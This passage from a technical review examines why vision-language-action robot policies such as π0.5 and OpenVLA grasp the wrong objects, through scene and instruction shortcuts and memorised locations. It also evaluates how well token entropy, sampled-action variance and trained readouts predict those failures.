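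Fang and colleagues also created the imbalance themselves on a real arm, by training π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and one demonstration of each alternative. In a scene with three identical white cups, the 20 demonstrations all picked up the middle one. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 attempts when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. Each time it went for the wrong cup, it lifted it successfully. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta and the same imbalance, the robot chose the wrong can in only one of 20 requests for the two drinks demonstrated only once, so an imbalanced dataset doesn't always produce a shortcut.

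The errors can also come late in a task. When the instruction was to put only an apple on a tray, the robot often went on to add a banana, as it had in training.

If the requested object is absent, the robot usually doesn't stop. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that policies then grasp unrelated objects or knock over obstacles. It attributes this to training data made up entirely of successful demonstrations, which include no impossible requests and no examples of waiting. Nothing in such data would teach a policy to lower its token probabilities because a request is impossible.

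LIBERO-PRO's results for changed instructions are less reliable than they seemed. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the benchmark's released code read the instruction from a file name. In tests with a new task, the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Given the correct instruction, π0.5 completed between 11.0% and 53.0% of the new tasks, depending on the suite, compared with more than 90% of the original ones.

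The soup episode isn't affected, since it used the original instruction. But if Zhou and colleagues ran their nonsense strings through the same code, the policy would have received a normal instruction instead, which could explain why the arm didn't hesitate.

### A scene preference that outweighs the words

The usual explanation is that the scene preference described earlier outweighs the words. Lian and colleagues write the instruction's contribution as a fraction, where $v$ is the image:

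$$\pi(a \mid v,\ell) = p(a \mid v)\cdot\frac{p(\ell \mid a,v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The fraction is the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action, divided by its probability given the scene alone. If every recording that shows a bottle has the instruction "pick up the bottle", both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and only the scene preference is left.

The same point can be put as a limit on what the words can contribute:

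$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the largest reduction in training loss that a policy can get from using the instruction, as in the cup example. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this uncertainty is small in most robot datasets. A recording contains many images but only one instruction, and if a drawer is visible, the task probably involves opening or closing it.

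These formulas describe the training data. They can't predict the robot's action when an instruction never occurred in that scene, because its probability $p(\ell \mid v)$ in the data is zero and the fraction is undefined. The network still produces an action, and only an experiment can establish whether the scene or the words determine it. If the explanation is right, changing the relative influence of the scene and the words should change how often the robot grasps the wrong object.

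Fang and colleagues first weakened the scene's influence by removing the training task's object from it. The average rate of touching the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The explanation predicts this, but an arm that grasped objects at random would also touch the right one more often with fewer to choose from. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object only 31.9% of the time, up from 6.8%.

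Their second intervention, counterfactual action guidance, strengthens the words instead. At each step it computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{guided}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the policy moves the gripper 10 mm to the left without an instruction and 8 mm when asked for the object on the right. With $\omega = 1$, the action stays at 8 mm. With $\omega = 3$, it becomes 4 mm, still to the left.

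In the simplest version, the same network computes both actions. If the words had no effect on its output, the difference would be zero and guidance would change nothing at any $\omega$. For π0.5, guidance with $\omega = 1.5$ raised the rate of touching the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, so the instruction must already have been shifting π0.5's actions in the right direction, but too weakly. For OpenVLA-OFT, even $\omega = 3$ raised the rate only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so its output depended very little on which object the instruction named.

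A second version takes the action predicted without an instruction from a separate policy trained only on images. This raised the rates to 46.3% for π0.5 and 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. It also reduced OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the old task from 78.6% to 41.0%, but completion of the requested task rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, so much of the drop came from the arm failing at both tasks.

Weakening the instruction made wrong grasps more common, and the effect was larger than that of strengthening it, which made them rarer. When the experimenters trained π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, contact with the requested object in the Spatial scenes fell from 39.3% to 9.5% of attempts, while contact with the training object rose from 61.3% to 89.3%. Together, these results are good evidence that the balance between scene and instruction causes many of these failures.

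Training on more balanced data also helped, although the samples were small. When trained without demonstrations of the alternative tasks, π0.5 never picked up the left or right cup or put a cup in the basket. After training on two demonstrations of each task, it picked up the left cup in 4 of 10 attempts, picked up the right cup in 2 of 10, and put a cup in the basket in 8 of 10.

LangForce adds a training term that rewards the model for internal action features from which the instruction can be recovered. It raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. This result is weaker support for the shortcut explanation, because success can rise for many reasons and the success rate doesn't show whether the robot grasped the wrong object less often.

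### When a word triggers the wrong motion

A robot can also go to the wrong place because of the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot has to choose between two objects, one higher in the scene than the other. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The policies had seen all the objects and positions in training, where "red" went with a downward movement. The experimenters then tested new combinations of instruction and layout, with the red object at the top. The table shows how often each policy chose the right object.

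| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Adding the accuracies in the two colour columns tests whether the policy used the colour word. If the word had no effect, the policy would choose the red object equally often under both instructions, and the sum could be at most 100%. A policy that always followed the word would reach 200%. Being-H0.5's sum is 140%, so it used the word to some extent but also favoured the object at the top.

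GR00T's total is 10%. The paper reports that the word "red" sent GR00T's arm downwards wherever the red object was. GR00T responded strongly to the word by repeating the movement that had accompanied it in training. The total alone doesn't show this, because an arm that grasped nothing would also have a low total.

π0.5's total is 105%, about what a policy that ignored the colour word would score. But it also often stopped early. The paper suggests that the word favoured moving down while the image favoured moving up, and that the two cancelled out in a policy with continuous output. If so, an autoregressive policy might behave differently in the same conflict. It could divide its probability between an "up" token and a "down" token, and the software would still have to pick one. The arm would then move decisively, but the entropy would reveal the conflict.

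#### Old tasks under new instructions

Chen and colleagues looked at what the robot did instead of the requested task. One person watched 381 rollouts of π0.5 and labelled each by the task it most resembled. A second person independently labelled 117 of them, and the two agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had repeated a familiar behaviour. The table covers the main tests that changed the instruction, and leaves out those that only moved objects. In the table, "requested task" includes approximate attempts.

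| Change to the instruction | Rollouts | Original task | Another trained task | Requested task | Mixture or no clear task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Long: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
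| Long: instruction from another task | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot repeated the original task in 65% of these rollouts and did what the instruction asked in 10%. Ignoring the instruction could explain the Spatial and Long results, but not the Goal results. In Goal, several changes to the instruction at once led the robot to carry out a different trained task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The scene had not changed, so the new wording must have caused the switch.

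Chen and colleagues took 45 of the Goal rollouts where the robot switched tasks and compared each new instruction with the ten training instructions by word overlap alone. In 22 of the 45, the robot carried out the task whose instruction matched most closely, compared with the four or five expected by chance. π0.5 seems to have responded to unfamiliar instructions as if they were slightly garbled versions of familiar ones.

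A related result from Jiang and colleagues suggests that policies respond more to the general form of a sentence than to the objects it names. On the Object suite, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6% of attempts when random nouns replaced the objects in the instruction, but in only 64.9% when a random sentence replaced the whole instruction. So a policy whose behavior depends on the instruction can still pick up the wrong object.

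#### Making the words matter in training

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training data cause this. They retrained π0.5 with additional demonstrations in mirrored scenes, where the same instruction requires a different movement, so that the policy could not match each instruction to one fixed movement. When they named a new destination in the Spatial scenes, the retrained policy placed the object at the old destination in 3 of 30 rollouts, compared with 29 of 30 for the standard policy.

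When the instructions named a new object instead, the two policies completed the original task about equally often (70.0% and 73.3%). Every Spatial instruction in training had named the same black bowl, so neither policy needed to learn that the object's name mattered. Training had also adjusted different parts of the network in the retrained policy, but this doesn't easily explain why only one kind of error became rarer.

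### What token probabilities might show

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) is a rare direct comparison of a policy that uses action tokens, OpenVLA, with one that doesn't, OpenVLA-OFT. It gave both policies the instruction for another task from the same suite, kept the starting positions identical, and measured how often they still completed the scene's original task. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 2% of its success on the Object suite and 23% on Spatial. OpenVLA lost 92–100% of its success on each Object task, 71–100% on each Spatial task, and all of it on Goal and Long.

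OpenVLA depends on the words of the instruction much more than OpenVLA-OFT, the version that outputs continuous actions. Pertsch and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction between π0-FAST and π0. It isn't clear in either case that the action tokens cause the difference, because the models also differ in other ways. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, has a different training recipe.

A policy can depend on the words of an instruction without following the instruction. On the Long suite, none of the swapped instructions could be carried out in its scene, so OpenVLA's loss of success there can't have come from completing the swapped task.

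Rewording an instruction can change OpenVLA's action tokens even when the goal stays the same. Zollo and Zemel compared the model's first action under the original instruction with its first action under each of 20 rephrasings. All six movement tokens stayed the same in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, though the average change was small, about three to six bins. Because OpenVLA's output depends on the instruction, the earlier proof that no token score can separate success from failure doesn't apply to it exactly. But every rephrasing kept the same goal, so the comparison can't show how the probabilities change when the instruction asks for a different object.

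Fang and colleagues have indirect evidence on that point. They plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 attempts at pick-and-place tasks. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around one object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the old one, and with no instruction they went mostly to the old one. The policy only partly ignored the new instruction, so an autoregressive policy that behaved this way might show some uncertainty.

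The policy might also show no uncertainty. Suppose 25 of the 50 grasps go to each object. The policy might give each direction a probability of 0.5 at the start of every attempt, in which case the entropy of that choice is 0.69. Or small differences in the starting position might determine the choice, with the policy nearly certain every time. The plots of grasp positions would look the same in both cases. Even in the first case, the uncertainty may last for only one step, as it did with the two identical cups.

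How confident the policy is likely to be also depends on why it fails. If the instruction's words have no effect, the token probabilities are the same as in a success under the training instruction. If one word determines the motion by itself, as "red" seemed to for GR00T, the probabilities could be just as high, because that word always appeared with that motion in training.

Uncertainty should appear mainly when the scene and the words favour different actions with similar strength. In the earlier cup example, the scene favoured the red cup by 49 to 1 and the words favoured the blue cup by 10 to 1, which gave an entropy of 0.46. If the words favoured the blue cup by 40 to 1, the arm would still go to the wrong cup, but the entropy would be 0.69, nearly the maximum. The most ingrained errors would therefore be harder to detect than those the policy nearly avoided.

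No study of robot manipulation appears to have tested this by recording token entropy while swapping the instruction. The closest study is *NavBind* (2026), which examines navigation policies at points where a route forks. It takes a fixed sequence of action tokens, such as those for the left-hand route, and computes its average negative log-probability under each of two instructions. This can detect an effect of the instruction even when the policy generates the same route both times. The equivalent for a robot arm would be to record the tokens of a successful reach for the red cup, then compute their probability under an instruction to reach for the blue one.

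## Experiments that move or alter the objects

Several groups have changed the scene while keeping the instruction the same and measured the policy's uncertainty, though mostly with flow-based policies. A policy can fail such tests because it has memorised where an object stood in training and sends the arm there, wherever the object is now.

### An arm that returns to the old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object on the table, then recorded which object was nearest when the gripper first closed. When asked for the alphabet soup, a policy that finds it in the image would close on the soup, while one that has memorised its location would close on the object now there.

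Five of the policies closed the gripper at the object's old location in 796 of 800 attempts. π0-FAST, which generates action tokens, did so in 199 of 200. π0.5 was the exception, closing the gripper at the old location in 121 of 200 attempts and on the moved object in 42.

The suite makes this kind of memorising easy. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that the target stands in one of only two positions across all ten tasks, so a policy can learn an object's name as a position. It also cites LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard, where OpenVLA and π0 have success rates of zero on all four suites once positions change, and π0.5 has rates between 8% and 38%. (The fault in LIBERO-PRO's code shouldn't matter here, because the instruction stays the same.)

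After a swap, the named object's old location is also where the scene's usual task takes place, so the result doesn't show whether the arm went there because of the scene or the words. To find out, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and named a different object that was not where it had been in training. The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of attempts.

| Policy | Location of the scene's usual task | Named object's training location | Named object itself |
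|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA (a policy built to run fast with little memory) mostly acted on the scene rather than the instruction, another case of the vision shortcut. The three π policies responded to the instruction, but they went to where the named object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

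#### Attention on the moved object

In π0.5, the error occurs even though part of the network responds to the object's new position. Attention is the weight that determines how much one token draws on another. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the object's name to each patch of the camera image. In π0.5, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 1.3 times when they named another object. With the object's own name, the ratios were only 0.8 for π0 and 1.2 for π0-FAST, so those two policies may fail to locate the object.

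Attention alone doesn't show that the new position affects the movement. To test whether it does, the experimenters blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the action in π0.5. One goes through the image tokens, which receive information from the words and can then mark the named object. The other goes directly from the words to the part of the network that generates the action.

With both routes open, π0.5 closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. This strict count excludes tasks where the swap put the object at another task's target position. Blocking the route through the image reduced the count to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

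The same instruction therefore directs the arm towards the object by the route through the image, and towards the object's old location by the other route. Both routes led to the same place in training, so the loss did little to favour the one through the image.

Another test supports the idea that the direct route carries a location. In a task with orange juice, the experimenters gave the image tokens no instruction and gave the action part the instruction for a different object. The gripper closed at that object's training location in all 50 attempts, compared with 30 of 50 when neither the image tokens nor the action part received an instruction.

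The two routes aren't fully separate, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image. The blocking tests cover only π0.5 and π0, which are both flow-based.

#### Small and large displacements

Memorised locations matter less when an object moves only a little. In scenes from the Goal suite, Zhang and colleagues moved objects and left the old locations empty. π0-FAST reached the object in 80% of attempts when it had moved less than 20 cm, 50% at 20 to 30 cm, and 3% beyond that. The figures for π0.5 were 100%, 55% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the view near the gripper helps a policy adjust a familiar movement but not redirect it.

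These experiments did not measure uncertainty. π0-FAST's token probabilities could be as high when it reaches for the wrong object as when it reaches successfully, or they could fall because a swap changes the image.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) measured the uncertainty of π0.5 on altered versions of all four LIBERO suites. Since π0.5 has no token probabilities, they generated five action chunks from the same image, starting each from different random noise, and computed the variance across the chunks. They averaged this variance over five consecutive predictions and used the highest average as the rollout's score.

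They also kept the noise fixed and varied the model. They made four copies of π0.5, each with small random changes to the weights of the part that processes the image and the instruction. The score was how much the copies and the original disagreed.

The experiments used three kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO: changes to the objects' positions, the surroundings, and the objects' appearance. Each of the 12 combinations had 500 rollouts, for a total of 6,000. The table lists the AUROC for sampled actions first, then for altered weights.

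| Suite | Positions | Surroundings | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.943 / 0.961 | 0.794 / 0.823 | 0.877 / 0.947 |
| Object | 0.484 / 0.640 | 0.775 / 0.803 | 0.948 / 0.958 |
| Goal | 0.848 / 0.891 | 0.736 / 0.874 | 0.856 / 0.892 |
| Long | 0.819 / 0.852 | 0.838 / 0.872 | 0.849 / 0.878 |

Changed positions in the Object suite are the clear outlier. π0.5 succeeded in 105 of those rollouts and failed in 395, a success rate of 21.0%. With this many rollouts, chance typically shifts an AUROC by about 0.03, so 0.484 is no different from guessing. The 0.640 from altered weights is a real but weak signal.

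The other values may be too high. A rollout's score is its maximum over time, so longer rollouts have more chances to score high. Failures usually last longer, and Lee and Har don't describe any control for length. Failures in the Object suite presumably also lasted longer, but their scores still didn't stand out from those of successes.

Pooling tasks could also account for much of the 0.943, because success rates varied widely between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues changed the objects' positions in the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at one task and 0% at two others.

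#### The bowl and the missing plate

The failures seem to differ between the two suites. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with changed positions, π0.5 first grasped the requested object in 90.0% of Spatial attempts but succeeded in only 45.2%, which means that many failures came after a correct grasp. In the Object suite, it first grasped the requested object in just 22.0% of attempts and succeeded in 16.6%.

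An episode that Lee and Har describe from the Spatial suite fits this pattern. The arm picked up the bowl correctly, then put it down where the plate had been in training, although the plate was now elsewhere. The disagreement between altered copies crossed the alarm threshold before the failure, so a movement to a memorised location can come with a warning. Lee and Har don't show the score from sampled actions for this episode, so it's unclear whether the unaltered policy's output would also have given a warning.

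### Why repeated samples can agree on the wrong movement

Suppose that in every demonstration with the instruction to pick up the soup, the arm moved 20 cm to the left. A flow-based policy trained on these demonstrations turns any starting noise into roughly that movement. Now someone moves the soup. If the policy generates the movement from the word "soup" alone, five samples might all be between 19.9 and 20.1 cm, even though they may end 15 cm away from the soup.

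Samples from one model vary when the demonstrations contain several movements for similar situations. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) found unusually high variation when π0.5 had to put two moka pots on a stove. The robot can start with either pot, so a large part of this variation reflects a choice between two good options.

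Lee and Har explain the difference between their two scores by splitting the variance of an action $a$, given the input $x$, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x,\theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x,\theta]\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the averages run over all the weights that are plausible given the training data. The first term is the variation among samples from a single model, averaged over models. The second is how much the average action varies between models. Sampling from one fixed model can measure only the first kind of variation.

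In the soup example, a model that locates the soup and one that memorises its position would fit the recordings equally well. Their outputs would differ only after the soup moves, which would make the second term large. But small random changes to the weights may not turn a memorising model into one that locates objects. The altered copies could then all go to the same wrong place, which might explain why their AUROC is only 0.640, though Lee and Har didn't test this.

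#### How far this carries over to token entropy

Token entropy also comes from one fixed model, so it could be low for a memorised movement for the same reason. But the variance of actions sampled from a flow-based policy is only an analogue of the token entropy that Tang and colleagues compute for OpenVLA, because the variance covers a whole chunk and depends on physical distance. In *SAFE*, the two measures gave clearly different results for OpenVLA, so 0.484 for π0.5 isn't an estimate of how token entropy would perform.

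Lee and Har also tested a score closer to token entropy. They sorted the sampled gripper positions into bins and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. The score's AUROC for changed positions in the Object suite was 0.428, so failures tended to look slightly more certain than successes.

#### Average uncertainty that rises with distance

Ben-Ami and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with these low values. They shifted objects by increasing amounts in all ten Object tasks and estimated how many different final actions were still compatible with a partly generated one. The average estimate rose with every increase in the shift, while π0.5's success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.2%.

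Both results can be true. If a shift raises the uncertainty of every rollout from 1.0 to 1.5, the average rises, but the AUROC among the shifted rollouts is still 0.5. The AUROC of 0.484 therefore doesn't show that π0.5 was as certain as in a normal scene, because its samples may have varied more than usual in both successes and failures. A swap may also cause less uncertainty than a gradual shift, because there is still an object where the arm arrives.

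### Seven kinds of change to OpenVLA

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an autoregressive policy, on the ten Spatial tasks with the seven kinds of change from LIBERO-Plus. Each kind of change had 200 rollouts. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes, and every combination of task and change produced both successes and failures.

The recorded data include the robot's commands but not the token probabilities. A small model used only the size of the commands, how much they changed from step to step, and how often the gripper command switched. After 60 steps, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks held out of its training. Adding the type of experimental change and OpenVLA's internal state as inputs raised the AUROC to 0.85. No rollout had ended by step 60, so rollout length can't explain the result.

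OpenVLA's movement commands were more erratic in failed attempts than in successful ones. The typical difference between consecutive commands was about a third larger in failures, and it was larger in 58 of the 70 combinations of task and object change, so variation between tasks doesn't explain the gap. OpenVLA's output often contained signs of failure, though perhaps not in its token probabilities.

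Some failures were harder to spot. After one change of background, nothing looked wrong at step 60, and the model's predicted risk of failure was 42%. The arm then barely moved for about 110 steps, and the episode timed out. Zhu and colleagues also describe OpenVLA lifting or carrying as if it held an object that it hadn't secured. Token probabilities could well stay high after a missed grasp, but the paper doesn't report how many of these episodes occurred.

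Layout changes were also the hardest to recognise from the first image and instruction. A classifier detected 61% of them and all of the camera changes. This is consistent with the idea that moving objects makes a scene look less unusual than changing the viewpoint does.

#### Covering part of the image

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) placed a black rectangle over the camera image. OpenVLA's success rate on five long tasks fell from 57% to 17%. They measured uncertainty by making small random changes to each image and computing how much the resulting actions varied.

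Within failed rollouts, this variation was no higher shortly before the failure than at other times (AUROC 0.496). That result doesn't show whether failed rollouts had more variation overall than successful ones. A readout of the policy's internal state did far better, but Mahato and Ren tested it on the same tasks and starting positions they used to train it.

The test with altered colours is hard to interpret. OpenVLA didn't fail once in 100 attempts, although it had failed 43 times with the normal colours.

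### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

A monitor could check whether the input resembles the training data instead of examining the output. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) did this for SmolVLA by comparing its internal representation of an observation with those of the demonstrations. Their score is near 0 when there are similar demonstrations and near 1 when there are none.

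When the target was moved by 10 cm, one version of the score separated the altered starting scenes from the normal ones with an AUROC of 0.82. A version that used only the wrist camera reached 0.92, while one that used only the camera overlooking the workspace reached 0.67. These values measure how well the score detects the change, not how well it predicts failure.

Changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. But among the changes the score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others reduced it to zero. Changes to the scene, which the score detected only moderately well, reduced success by about 40 points.

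The score measures whether similar demonstrations exist and uses no information about which attempts succeed. For example, a new tablecloth may be unlike anything in the demonstrations without changing the right movement. A bottle in a spot familiar from another task may look ordinary but make a memorised movement wrong. Keller and colleagues add that a policy can fail even in a situation its demonstrations cover.

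Such scores predicted failure among the normal starting positions of the same task with an AUROC of at most 0.61, and scores based on a single policy's entropy were near chance or below it. Part of this error is unavoidable, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, which no score computed before the robot moves can predict.

Unfamiliarity can still be a good warning of failure when the two are closely linked. Lee and Har trained π0.5 on a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. In 50 attempts, a score for how unfamiliar the policy's internal representations were had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.803 for a score based on sampled actions. On the 12 simulated suites, the same kind of unfamiliarity score averaged 0.736 and fell as low as 0.542.

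### Visible changes and uncertain causes

For π0.5, sampled actions helped predict failure after changes to the surroundings, to the objects' appearance, and to positions in three of the four suites. They did not help after position changes in the fourth suite, Object. OpenVLA's commands became more erratic in many failures across the seven kinds of change, but its sensitivity to small image changes did not help predict failures with a covered image.

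A memorised location is the most likely cause of the undetected failures in the Object suite, but no study has both shown this and measured uncertainty in the same rollouts. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the arm went, and Lee and Har recorded how much the sampled actions varied. π0.5 had similar success rates in the two studies (16.6% and 21.0%), so many of the failures were probably the same. But Lee and Har don't report where the arm went in the Object suite, and their example of a memorised location comes from the Spatial suite.

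Blocking the direct route gives good evidence that this route contributes to π0.5's wrong grasps. The other studies can't establish a cause in this way. Keller and colleagues say that their scores can identify an unfamiliar input but not whether it caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues say that their model's features explain its risk score, not the physical cause.

The evidence on memorised locations in autoregressive policies is only behavioural. Recording π0-FAST's token probabilities before and after a swap would show whether the policy is as confident when moving toward the wrong object as it was when moving toward the right one.

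## Trained readouts and probes of the policy's internal state

Even when every raw token score looks normal, there may be signs of a failure in the pattern of token probabilities over time, or in the vectors the policy computes before it chooses a token. A readout trained on labelled rollouts can detect such signs, but it can also score well by recognising hard tasks or robots that are already stuck.

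### The best possible forecast

At each step, a readout forecasts the probability $f$ that the attempt will succeed. Suppose the true probability at that point is $V$, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The expected penalty is then

$$V(1-f)^2 + (1-V)f^2 = (f-V)^2 + V(1-V)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is the value, $f = V$, which measures task progress. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call the penalty at each step the sequential Brier score, and their theorem extends the result to tasks that give rewards along the way. Forecasting success is therefore the same problem as estimating a value function, and reinforcement learning has long had methods for doing that.

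A readout that receives only token probabilities usually can't reach this optimum. Its best forecast is the average of $V$ over all attempts that produce the same probabilities. For the policy that always goes left, that average is 0.5 if people ask for the red and the blue cup equally often. Few real failures are likely to be hidden this completely, so only measurement can show how much the probabilities reveal.

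### Learning from the next forecast

The simplest way to train a readout is to compare every forecast in a rollout with the final outcome. If the robot places the first of two pots perfectly and drops the second, this method treats the first placement as part of a failure.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal differences instead, comparing each forecast with the one that follows it:

$$G(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f_\theta(h_t) - f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f_\theta(h_T) - y\right)^2$$

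Here $h_t$ is the readout's input up to step $t$, $y$ is the outcome, $\theta$ denotes the readout's weights, and $\theta^-$ denotes the weights of an older copy.

In a successful rollout with four steps, both copies might currently forecast 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The update pulls the first forecast towards 0.6, the second towards 0.4, the third towards 0.8 and the last towards the outcome, 1. After a number of updates, the new weights replace those of the older copy, and the process continues. Information about the outcome first reaches the last step and then spreads backwards. Training directly on outcomes would pull all four forecasts towards 1.

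Temporal differences help by sharing evidence between rollouts. Suppose the robot lifted a pot in 100 rollouts and succeeded in 80. In ten of those rollouts it had approached from the left, and by chance only five of the ten succeeded. Direct training would give the left approach a forecast of 0.5. Temporal differences would pass back the forecast for holding the pot, 0.8, which draws on all 100 rollouts. This is the better estimate as long as the direction of approach makes no difference after the lift.

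### Readouts of token probabilities

For OpenVLA, the readout receives the ten highest probabilities for each of the seven tokens, or 70 numbers per step. It is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, so it can respond to patterns across steps that an average would hide.

The table gives AUROC in percent, first on new rollouts of tasks seen in training and then on held-out tasks. Each value is averaged over 21 random choices of held-out tasks. The ranges cover five raw scores and five versions of a readout that, like the one in *SAFE*, takes the policy's internal vectors as input.

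| Policy and setting | Raw token scores | Token readout, direct training | Token readout, temporal differences | Internal-state readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 47–55 / 47–56 | 72.7 / 72.3 | 74.2 / 72.7 | 71–74 / 60–70 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 46–53 / 44–53 | 69.7 / 67.1 | 78.9 / 73.0 | 76–88 / 70–83 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 45–62 / 46–63 | 87.7 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.4 | 79–92 / 68–86 |
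| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 49–53 / 47–50 | 59.3 / 53.3 | 64.2 / 57.4 | 62–80 / 51–68 |

On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's token probabilities contain considerable information about failure that the raw scores don't capture. Most of the improvement over the raw scores comes simply from training on outcomes. Using temporal differences adds 1.5 points on seen tasks and 0.4 on held-out ones, but results vary by about 4 points depending on which tasks are held out. Temporal differences helped more on the two real arms.

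None of the internal-state readouts did better than the token readout for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. The internal vectors may still contain more information, since they have thousands of dimensions and a readout trained on only 210 rollouts can easily pick up accidental patterns.

Rollout length can't predict the outcome here, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut the LIBERO rollouts the way *SAFE* did, and all real-arm attempts at the same task had the same length.

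These readouts transfer poorly to new settings. The one trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO rollouts reached an AUROC of only 53.7% on the WidowX arm, compared with 73.0% for one trained on that arm. They also need many failed rollouts for training. For an internal-state readout of a policy in the π0 family, discarding 90% of the failed training rollouts cut the AUROC on held-out tasks from 82.9% to 59.5%. One remedy is to keep training the readout after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) refits a linear readout after every episode, and the refitted readout ranked failures better than a fixed one on four of five test suites.

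### Labels for single steps

A rollout's outcome doesn't show which step went wrong. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) had a person label every step (a whole action chunk) at which the robot's action did not contribute to progress. They then trained a readout to predict at each step whether π0-FAST should ask for help.

The readout receives four numbers for each token. Two are the entropy and the negative log-probability. The other two estimate the ambiguity of the situation and the gaps in the policy's knowledge. *INSIGHT* computes these estimates from the scores that enter the softmax function, and treats higher scores as more evidence. Softmax discards the overall size of the scores, so scores of 1 and 3 produce the same probabilities as 11 and 13. A small transformer then processes the sequence of tokens.

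The tests used 160 rollouts of four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot. The readout matched the person's label on 88.7% of steps, while a threshold on entropy matched it on 48.4%. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about 27% of steps needed help, so a monitor that never flagged a step would have been right about 73% of the time. A version of the readout trained only on episode outcomes was only slightly better, at 76.2%. It detected 18.5% of the steps that needed help, compared with 78.4% for the version trained on step labels.

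Performance fell when the experimenters moved the objects or introduced new ones. In those tests, the readout trained on step labels agreed with the person on 68.6% of steps and caught 42.7% of the steps that needed help. Memorised locations could have caused some of the missed cases, but the paper doesn't report results by type of failure.

Transfer from LIBERO to the WidowX arm failed, but Karli and colleagues found that a readout trained on their real robot correctly classified 82.0% of π0-FAST's LIBERO rollouts, compared with 93.6% for a readout trained on LIBERO itself. Failed LIBERO rollouts last longer and so have more chances to trigger an alarm, and the paper describes no correction for this.

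### Changing the policy's own confidence

Instead of adding a readout, Godwin trained OpenVLA's own token probabilities on outcomes, as described earlier.

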